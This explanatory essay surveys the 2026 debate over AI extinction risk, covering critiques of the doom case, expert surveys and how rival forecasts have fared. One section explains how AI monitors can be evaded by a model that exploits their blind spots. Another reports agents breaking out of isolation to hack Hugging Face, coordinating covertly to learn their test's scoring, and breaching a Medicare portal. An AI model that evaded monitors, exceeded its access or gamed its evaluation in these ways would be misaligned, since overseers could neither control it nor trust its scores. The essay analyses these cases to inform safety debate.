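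Marcus calls the book's account of extinction weak and unconvincing. He thinks people who make such predictions underestimate humanity and know nothing about how wars work. In *More Was Possible*, a review for Asterisk, Clara Collier makes the more general complaint that the book is full of premises Yudkowsky and Soares never fully explain.

Killing everyone is much harder than killing most people. A catastrophe that killed 99.99 per cent of 8 billion people would leave 800,000 alive, scattered across islands, mines, ships and polar research stations. A superintelligence would have to find them and keep its own power stations and chip factories running without human workers. It would also have to succeed on the first attempt, because a failed attack would alert the survivors.

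Pinker argues that every intelligent system is limited by knowledge that it can get only through observation and experiment. This point has some force here, because nobody can practise exterminating humanity beforehand. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replies, much as he did to Narayanan and Kapoor, that nobody has a compelling reason to expect progress to stop at about human level. That answers anyone who thinks AI will stop improving, but it doesn't show that a very intelligent machine could be sure an untried plan would work.

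Overcoming these difficulties would take time, but the machine might be able to wait. The AI in *AI 2027* doesn't attack until it has its own factories. If a machine could wait decades while people automated the economy, it would no longer need them to run the power stations. It also wouldn't need to kill everyone to cause an existential catastrophe. If 800,000 people survived but were permanently powerless, humanity would have lost its future even though Marcus was right about extinction.

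Yudkowsky and Soares also answer the demand for details with a chess analogy. A beginner playing a grandmaster can be almost certain of losing without knowing which move will decide the game. A beginner who could predict that move would play as well as the grandmaster. In the same way, people shouldn't expect to foresee how a superintelligence would defeat them, and flaws in any particular story of how it would happen don't make them safe.

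This reply shows that failing to imagine a method is weak evidence that no method exists, but not that one does exist. In noughts and crosses, a child who has learned the right moves can always draw, even against a perfect player, because neither player can force a win. Chess also starts both players with the same pieces, whereas a superintelligence would start with humans in control of the electricity, the chips and the weapons. A grandmaster with only a king and a pawn will usually lose to a club player with a full set of pieces.

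The reply also proves too much if people use it without limit. It would equally defend the claim that a superintelligence could travel faster than light, since a weaker mind couldn't foresee how. Believers therefore need some independent reason to think that ways to destroy humanity exist. One such reason is that people have already invented weapons that could kill hundreds of millions, and a superintelligence would presumably find more. This makes an enormous disaster plausible but doesn't justify near-certainty that everyone would die.

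A Lawfare review of the book makes a similar judgement. It lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, how hard alignment is, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Yudkowsky's record also gives some reason to discount his confidence. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once predicted that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right. Marcus's advice about the book, in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, is neither to panic nor to dismiss it.

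### Whether control is enough without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep AI from doing great harm without first giving it the right goals. In passages that the AI Futures Project quotes, they describe a range of methods between locking an AI in a box and having a person approve its every action. An auditor can test a system before its release and at intervals afterwards. A monitor can watch it at work and call in a person when it does something unexpected. Developers can also follow the principle of *least privilege*, an old computer security rule that gives a program only the access its job requires. An agent that books meetings, for example, needs access to the calendar but not the company's bank account.

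They don't oppose alignment, and credit it with making language models less offensive and easier to sell. But they argue that a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful. The same email asking customers to update their details could be a bank's routine message or an attempt to steal passwords. Banning models from writing such emails would block honest users. Filtering suspicious messages and training people to recognise them works better, and does so whatever the model's goals are.

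The AI Futures Project agrees that control is important, but only in the early stage, when AI is close to human level. In the hopeful ending of its scenario, a mediocre control system gives people enough time to find something better. It expects the comparison with email fraud to fail for more capable systems, and cites a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens that people should choose a good password unless their enemy is the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, in which case they will lose whatever password they choose.

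Ordinary computer security assumes that the defender's own tools, such as spam filters, aren't helping the attacker. Intelligence agencies can't assume that about their staff, so they restrict access to secret files and also put a great deal of effort into checking that employees aren't spies. Alexander and his colleagues think a superintelligence would need the same treatment, and that it is safer not to have a superintelligent enemy in the first place.

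A monitor can be much less reliable against a model that is trying to evade it than against one that makes mistakes. Suppose a monitor recognises 99 out of 100 kinds of harmful action. If a model makes mistakes at random, the monitor catches 99 per cent of them. If the model is trying to avoid detection and can work out which kind the monitor misses, the monitor may catch none of its harmful actions. A second monitor helps only if it misses different kinds of action, which is unlikely if both are copies of the same model.

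Limits on access don't have this weakness to the same degree, because they don't depend on outwitting the machine. A superintelligence with no connection to the outside world couldn't hack anything, but it also couldn't do most of what people would build it for. If it only gave advice, it could still influence the people who took that advice. Any company that restricted its AI this tightly would also be under pressure from rivals that didn't. Control without alignment is therefore a reasonable plan for AI that people can still supervise, but for superintelligence it depends on people choosing to give up much of the benefit.

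### What misbehaving models show

The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, was a failure of control, because the AI agents involved were supposed to be isolated. In August, the independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test would score them. According to Maxwell, Anthropic and Meta have since admitted to similar hacks by their own AI systems.

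This is some evidence against the view that machines won't seek power unless someone gives them a drive to do so. Nobody gave these agents a desire to break into another company. They were trying to do well in a test, and access to the company's computers was a means to that end, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. A simpler explanation is that training rewards high scores, so the agents may have learned to look for the scoring rules, much as some students learn to game exams. Neither explanation requires the agents to want to survive or to rule anyone.

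In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) draws a different lesson from another incident, in which an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. He thinks the real danger is mundane and that the laboratories' fixation on a coming "machine god" is making it worse. He is right that such breaches are already a security problem, and stronger defences and narrower permissions would be worth having whatever happens with superintelligence. But repeated escapes from systems run by some of the world's best-funded AI companies also make it harder to believe that ordinary security will hold against much more capable agents.

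None of these incidents came close to killing everyone, or to putting AI beyond human control. Scribner cites the *2026 International AI Safety Report*, which concluded that today's systems can't cause a loss of control. To do that, AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what it does, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The summer's agents showed some ability to get into other people's systems and evade oversight, but their success against a test environment is poor evidence about whether they could hold out against governments determined to stop them.

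The companies themselves are expressing more concern. In August, Anthropic still rated as low the risk that highly capable AI would do research on its own that led to catastrophic harm. But Maxwell reports that it was less confident of this than before and was seeing "early signs of potential acceleration". In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" and warned that AI doesn't have to match people at everything to be dangerous.

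## How expert opinion divides, and why

Hubinger and Pachocki are worried insiders, but other experts who know the technology just as well are not worried at all. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports two more high estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

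Surveys are a better guide than news reports to what experts typically think, because striking numbers are more likely to make the news. But survey results depend a great deal on whom the surveyors ask and how they word the question.

### Four groups in 2012 and 2013

Experts were already divided over the danger of AI in the early 1970s, when computers could do very little. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) mentions a poll from that time in which the AI pioneer Donald Michie questioned 67 computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the others called it substantial.

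For their own survey, Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 replied (31 per cent). They asked when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science. The median answers were a 10 per cent chance by 2022, a 50 per cent chance by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. Müller and Bostrom also asked how soon machines would then greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were a 10 per cent chance within two years of human-level AI and a 75 per cent chance within 30 years.

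Respondents then divided 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The last two columns of the table give each group's average answers.

| Group | Replies | Superintelligence within 30 years of human-level AI (median) | Good or extremely good | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 60% | 41% | 18% |
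| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 90% | 53% | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 55% | 61% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 50% | 60% | 8% |

The average across all respondents was an 18 per cent chance of existential catastrophe, but this figure depends heavily on who replied. People from the conferences on general intelligence were a fifth of those invited and more than two fifths of those who answered. If everyone invited had replied, and those who didn't reply thought like those in their group who did, the average would be about 12 per cent. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that the two most worried groups attended.

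### The 2023 survey and its critics

To avoid picking groups by interest, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote in October 2023 to about 20,000 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and offered to pay them for answering. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 per cent, compared with the 80 replies Etzioni received in 2016.

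About half of the respondents estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent. A second version of the question covered only catastrophes that happen because people can't control AI, and a third covered the next hundred years.

The answers to the second version were slightly too high to be consistent with the answers to the first, because losing control of AI is only one way that AI could destroy humanity and can't be more likely than all the ways put together. Of the people who got the second version, 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, against 47 per cent of those who got the first. Different people answered the two versions, so the four-point gap could be chance. But because people like round numbers, it was enough to double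 the median from 5 to 10 per cent.

The wording of the question had a much larger effect on the predicted dates. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they didn't give the same odds for every *occupation* until 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should have been close.

Optimism and concern about AI overlapped among the survey's respondents. About two thirds thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one, but nearly half of these optimists still saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. Of those asked, 55 per cent thought that people's concerns about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

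Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the survey's questions and declined to take part. He objected that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Some required respondents to assume that someone would eventually build machines better than people at every task, which not every AI researcher believes. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

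He is right about the question on whether such machines would be good or bad for humanity. The median answer was a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, assuming the machines exist. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that nobody will ever build them should halve that figure. But the direct question about extinction didn't include that assumption, and its median was also 5 per cent, so the assumption can't explain the result.

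A more general form of his worry is harder to answer, because asking about extinction may itself suggest that it is a serious possibility. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their estimates were nearly a million times lower when the question included the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed, but the 5 per cent figure is still not a measurement.

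Other critics suspected that the respondents were unrepresentative. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Scientific American that such surveys probably attract junior researchers and people keen to have their voices heard. Seniority made little difference to the answers. Grace adds in *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so people worried about extinction had no obvious reason to reply more often. She also found the same median, 5 per cent, among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

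This is a good defence against the charge of bias, but it gives another reason to doubt the number. If people who have hardly considered the subject give the same answer as everyone else, "5 per cent" may just be what a researcher writes for a danger that seems unlikely but not absurd. Grace accepts that the forecasts are rough. She thinks they matter mainly because people used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and the survey shows otherwise.

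### The surveys of 2026

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run a regular panel of computer scientists, economists, industry and policy professionals, and superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May. One question was how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, on a scale Nate Silver invented. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

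The experts gave an average probability of 35 per cent to level 8 (an impact on the scale of electricity), 24 per cent to level 9 and 11 per cent to level 10. The most likely single level therefore matches Narayanan and Kapoor's own comparison with electricity. But the experts thought a bigger impact was just as likely, and an impact on the scale of electricity within 14 years would be faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average level also rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

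The same survey covered artificial general intelligence, defined here as affordable AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all the desk work in every occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree it existed before 2100 and, if so, even odds of its arriving by 2050. On these figures, the overall chance of its arriving by 2050 is half of 80 per cent, or 40 per cent, and the chance reaches 50 per cent somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

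In May and June, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives their median answers for two futures. If progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, they put the risk at 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work, the figures are 5 and 10 per cent.

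The table compares the panel with other groups. The 2022 figures come from a forecasting tournament that Grace and colleagues cite. The last row comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which asked an audience at Harvard a slightly altered version of the 2023 survey's question before the event began.

| Who answered | Outcome | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
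| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |
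| Audience at Harvard, 2026 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | about 50% |

The rows cover different outcomes, so only some are directly comparable. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, for example, would fall far short of extinction. The Harvard audience had also chosen to spend time on the subject, which probably explains much of the gap between it and the published researchers. Averages can mislead too, because a minority of very high answers raised the researchers' mean to 16 per cent, more than three times their median.

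Disagreement about the pace of AI explains only a little of this spread. Suppose two people accept the panel's numbers, but one is certain that progress will be slow and the other that it will be rapid. Their estimates for 2100 would be 2 and 10 per cent, a fivefold difference. The individual estimates at the start of this section differ by far more, so people must also disagree about what very capable AI would do.

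*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of its experts' forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. It also found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in the forecasts. The rest came from each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all came to agree.

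### Whether the unworried know less

One explanation of the split is that the people who aren't worried haven't studied the arguments. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at a leading AI conference, and 111 replied. The respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for four of them.

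| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found that answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think it would have no goals of its own, someone could always switch it off, and others were exaggerating the danger. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and took catastrophic risks more seriously.

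The ratings suggest that disagreement is sharpest over whether people could turn off an advanced AI that was trying to preserve itself. The three groups differed enormously on that question, though all of them leaned towards thinking that advanced AI would try to preserve itself, with only slight differences between them. However, the figures for safety researchers come from about ten people at most, most of whom had taken part in the same fellowship programme in Cambridge.

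Field also asked how well people knew certain terms from safety research. Only 21 per cent knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and the people who knew it better were less likely to think the risks were overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Another term was "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Of the people who knew this term well, 15 per cent thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

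Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The correlation between knowing the research and worrying about AI can't show that, because worry may lead people to learn about the research. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone has more reason to read about it than someone who finds the idea silly. Similarly, people who can explain what a "rising sign" is are probably more likely than others to believe in astrology, but that doesn't mean learning the vocabulary would convince sceptics.

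A person's job could also produce the correlation. Suppose a survey covers 100 academics and ten safety researchers. Forty of the academics are worried. Ten academics know the term, and four of those ten are worried, the same share as among the other academics. The safety researchers all know the term and are all worried. Overall, 14 of the 20 people who know the term are worried (70 per cent), compared with 36 of the 90 who don't (40 per cent). Learning the term would seem to make people worry, even though it changed nobody's mind.

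Field's survey included a small experiment that bears on this more directly. Each participant read a randomly chosen short passage and then rated the statements again. Three of the passages warned about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell about AI, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about preventing the misuse of AI. None changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, a clear explanation by Russell might have made some difference. But the passages took only a few minutes to read and just 87 people reached this stage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

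The evidence that ignorance explains either side's view is weak. The most worried participants knew slightly less than the others about the technical side of machine learning, so sceptics could claim that worry comes from not understanding how AI works, just as others could claim that a lack of worry comes from not knowing safety research. Field tested people on the vocabulary of safety research but not on the sceptics' literature, such as the history of how slowly new technologies spread.

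### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

A better test of whether ignorance explains the split is to give both sides plenty of time to learn each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

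The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy tiny for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

Even the small shift in estimates had little to do with the discussion. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had been paying more attention to AI risk since the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they stayed so far apart.

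The institute had chosen the participants because they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The institute found the worried group through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and through the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major threat. The project therefore can't show how common either view is among experts, but it does show that well-informed people can discuss the matter for weeks without agreeing.

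Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The sceptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour rather than theoretical arguments, so the break-in at Hugging Face would probably influence them more than another essay. The worried group cared most about progress in alignment research, so evidence that resolved one side's doubts would often have little effect on the other.

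The groups agreed about more than one would guess from their headline numbers. The median sceptic saw a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields of mental work. The worried group's median was 88 per cent. The sceptics put the chance that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the worried group put it at 40 per cent. Severe harm meant extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low human well-being.

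The sceptics expected everything to take much longer than the worried group did, but they didn't think AI would stay weak or that it was safe. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics also thought AI would less often develop goals that could lead to extinction, that killing every human would remain difficult, and that society would respond better to the danger.

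These answers rested on different assumptions about what normally happens. Many sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, so anyone who predicts a sudden end to humanity has to prove it. The worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. If a more intelligent species usually displaces a less intelligent one, anyone who expects humanity to survive has to explain why this time would be different.

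When starting points are that far apart, two reasonable people can see the same evidence and still disagree. Suppose they learn something ten times as likely to happen if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. By the standard rule for updating probabilities, a person who began at 0.1 per cent should move to about 1 per cent, and one who began at 25 per cent should move to about 77 per cent. Both have taken the evidence seriously, but the first still thinks a catastrophe very unlikely. Moving that person to 25 per cent would take evidence more than 300 times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't.

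The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many steps. Both groups expected people to build very capable AI, but the classic case for concern has four more premises. To arrive at roughly their final estimates, the worried group would have to give each of these premises about a 70 per cent chance, and the sceptics about 19 per cent. Multiplied over four steps, that moderate difference makes the worried group's final estimate more than 150 times as high as the sceptics'.

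That difference matters less for policy than it seems to. Many of the sceptics found their own forecasts worryingly high. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought governments should respond to a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity just as they would to a 25 per cent chance.

### Who gains from the talk

A third explanation is that experts believe, or at least say, what benefits them. In October 2026 the science writer Philip Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry had imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. He thinks technology companies have cultivated a myth of extremely clever men who create things ordinary people can't understand, which makes the danger a sign of their genius. He complains that journalists hardly questioned Coxon and Hubinger because they assumed the people making the technology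 must know best.

Companies could gain from this kind of talk. An investor may think that a product powerful enough to end the world is also powerful enough to make a fortune, and a large company may welcome safety rules that a small rival can't afford to follow. But this explanation doesn't fit everyone who is worried. Coxon resigned from his company, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers. Good and Bostrom were writing about superintelligence long before there was an industry to promote. Ball himself says that the warnings are old, and that the companies now seem to believe their own myth. If they do, their warnings are sincere, but they could still be wrong.

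Other people accuse the industry of the opposite, playing down the risks. A company that sells AI has an interest in telling customers and regulators that AI is safe, and an engineer may not want to believe that a well-paid job is helping to endanger humanity. Field's results fit this account slightly better, because people in industry were the most inclined to call the risks overstated. But fewer than 20 of them answered, they were on average only a little more inclined to say so than academics were, and engineers don't decide what a company says in public.

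Researchers have interests at stake, as the companies do. Safety researchers get more money and attention if people fear AI, while those who study bias or privacy may lose some of both. Open Philanthropy helped pay for both the 2023 survey and the debate between sceptics and worried experts. Grace replies that money for such surveys is easy to find, so she has little reason to please any one funder, and that much of it goes to respondents, to make the sample less biased.

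If profession strongly shaped forecasts, forecasts should differ between professions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic differences between the panel's computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. Grace found that researchers in industry and at universities each gave a median risk of at least 5 per cent. These comparisons can't rule out that a particular executive is exaggerating, but they make it unlikely that self-interest explains the whole split.

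Critics can also attribute any statement to self-interest. If an executive warns of extinction, they can call it advertising, and they can do the same if the executive says that AI is safe. Since the company can gain from either statement, we can't tell from its interest which one is false.

A person's word deserves less weight when they have a motive for giving it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, then hears a warning from a company that would have issued it whether or not it was true. The warning is not evidence either way, so the estimate should stay at 5 per cent. Lowering it to zero would treat the company's motive as proof that AI is safe. A reassurance that the company would have given regardless shouldn't change the estimate either. Motives also don't affect the strength of an argument that anyone can check, such as the one about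 instrumental goals.

People's past forecasts are a better guide than their motives to whose judgement to trust, but so far they don't favour either side. In the 2022 tournament, domain experts were much more worried about AI than superforecasters were. The Forecasting Research Institute later checked 38 short-term predictions from the tournament whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. It found that the two groups had been about equally accurate and that both had underestimated how fast AI would improve.

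## What the rival forecasts predicted and what has happened

The teams behind the rapid-impact and normal technology views have both made predictions with dates. In July 2025, people from the two sides spent two days at a workshop looking for a strong disagreement about the near future, and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then brought the teams together to write the joint essay that Asterisk published in November. Because the two teams expected much the same of the next few years, the events of 2026 are a weaker test of who is right than people often assume.

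### What they agreed on, and where they parted

Both teams think AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists. For example, if an AI learns to write an insurer's routine letters, the clerk who wrote them can move on to difficult phone calls, and the insurer hands over more tasks only as it comes to trust the AI. Strong AGI would break this pattern because it would learn to handle the phone calls as quickly as the clerk could.

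The two teams disagree about how anyone could build strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a company can build it in a laboratory, for example by enlarging language models. In their view, whether a system counts as strong AGI depends on its surroundings as well as its design, so it would have to develop through long contact with the real world. The *AI 2027* team expects laboratory progress to be enough, and expects it to speed up dramatically once AI does all the research.

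Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI within a decade would mean their view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". Counting from the joint essay, that decade ends in November 2035. Strong AGI in 2050, after decades of learning on the job, might fit their view quite well.

### The moving date of strong AGI

In the joint essay, Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds of strong AGI by 2030, Thomas Larsen by 2033 and Eli Lifland by 2035. When they published *AI 2027* seven months earlier, their dates had been 2028, 2031 and 2031. Several newspapers then reported that the team had pushed back its doomsday. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project complained that reporters had exaggerated the change by comparing its old *most likely* year with its new *median*. A forecaster can consider 2027 the most likely single year and still think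 strong AGI will probably arrive later.

The dates have since moved earlier again. The table shows the date by which Kokotajlo and Lifland each saw a 50% chance of AI that matches top human experts at virtually all mental work. The last row is approximate because AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says in its text only that both dates moved about a year and a half earlier.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
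|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier in April, mainly because AI had improved at programming faster than the team expected. In August, it moved them slightly earlier again. It also clarified that it assumes development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

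Revising a forecast in both directions is reasonable when the evidence is mixed, though a date that moves by years within months shows how uncertain the forecast is, and a sceptic might give it little weight. The forecast would be less credible if its date always stayed equally far away, as the predicted date for human-level AI did for decades. Kokotajlo's date was about four and a half years away at the end of 2022 and a little over three years away in April 2026, so it got closer by less than half a year for each year that passed.

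### *AI 2027* against its own calendar

Kokotajlo and Lifland have also checked their scenario against events. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimated that the developments they could measure had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. By August 2026 their estimate was 70 to 90 per cent. At 75 per cent, a change the scenario places a year away would take 16 months.

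The scenario predicted that AI would score 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best actual score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario also predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, a forecast the team now counts as wrong.

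In the scenario, the leading company has annualised revenue of $55 billion and a value of $2.5 trillion in 2026. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). That is equivalent to $68 billion a year, which is ahead of the scenario. But the Associated Press put Anthropic's value at about $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November, well short of the scenario's figure.

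The team graded its own work, and the result depends on how it combined the measures. For 2025, averaging the individual predictions gives 75 per cent instead of about 65, partly because nearly half of them were about computing power. More importantly, the early part of the scenario was the least controversial. It describes better programming tools and growing revenue, which Narayanan and Kapoor could also accept. The two sides disagree about whether automated research then leads to superintelligence within about a year, and events haven't reached that stage.

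The next milestone is what the team calls an automated coder, an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. At 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, it would arrive in mid-2027.

### The shared predictions in December 2026

The joint essay contains several predictions that both teams endorsed.

| Prediction | Date | Position in December 2026 |
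|---|---|---|
| AI may match or beat experts on all the leading benchmarks | 2027 or 2028 | On course |
| AI may still fail at errands such as booking a flight | End of 2029 | Still open |
| AI can't independently discover new science | Early 2029 | Overtaken in mathematics |
| AI can't work alone for long periods | Until strong AGI | Overtaken for some software tasks |
| People still do most jobs | Early 2029 | Stands so far |
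| Alignment remains unsolved | No date | Stands so far |

The teams thought a single AI system might beat the best humans on every test of ability mentioned in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 or Gemini 2.5, which is a demanding standard. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, reports that by August 2026 AI had already become too capable for METR's test of how long a programming task it can finish alone. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd reports that by September models had reached 94 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

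The prediction about discovery failed more than two years early. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), people had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. In November, Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The communities behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified Claude's proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The mathematician Levent Alpöge guided the approach, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November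 2026).

People still chose these problems, which makes the word "independently" debatable, though a doctoral student gets credit for solving a problem that a supervisor suggested. The record is less clear in laboratory science. Anthropic announced in September that its agents had found a new enzyme system in DNA databases. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026), a biologist who had worked in Copenhagen called the finding essentially the same as unpublished work that the team there had shared with Claude.

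Narayanan and Kapoor have acknowledged evidence against the claim that AI can't work alone for long. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan, Kapoor and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that the agents might have copied existing code. But they accepted that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can do certain kinds of work for very long periods with little or no help.

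The prediction about booking a flight to Paris is harder to score. Both teams said only that they wouldn't be very surprised if AI still couldn't book one reliably by the end of 2029, and no outcome could contradict that. They disagree about how long such failures will last. The *AI 2027* team expects them to last probably no more than ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to last much longer.

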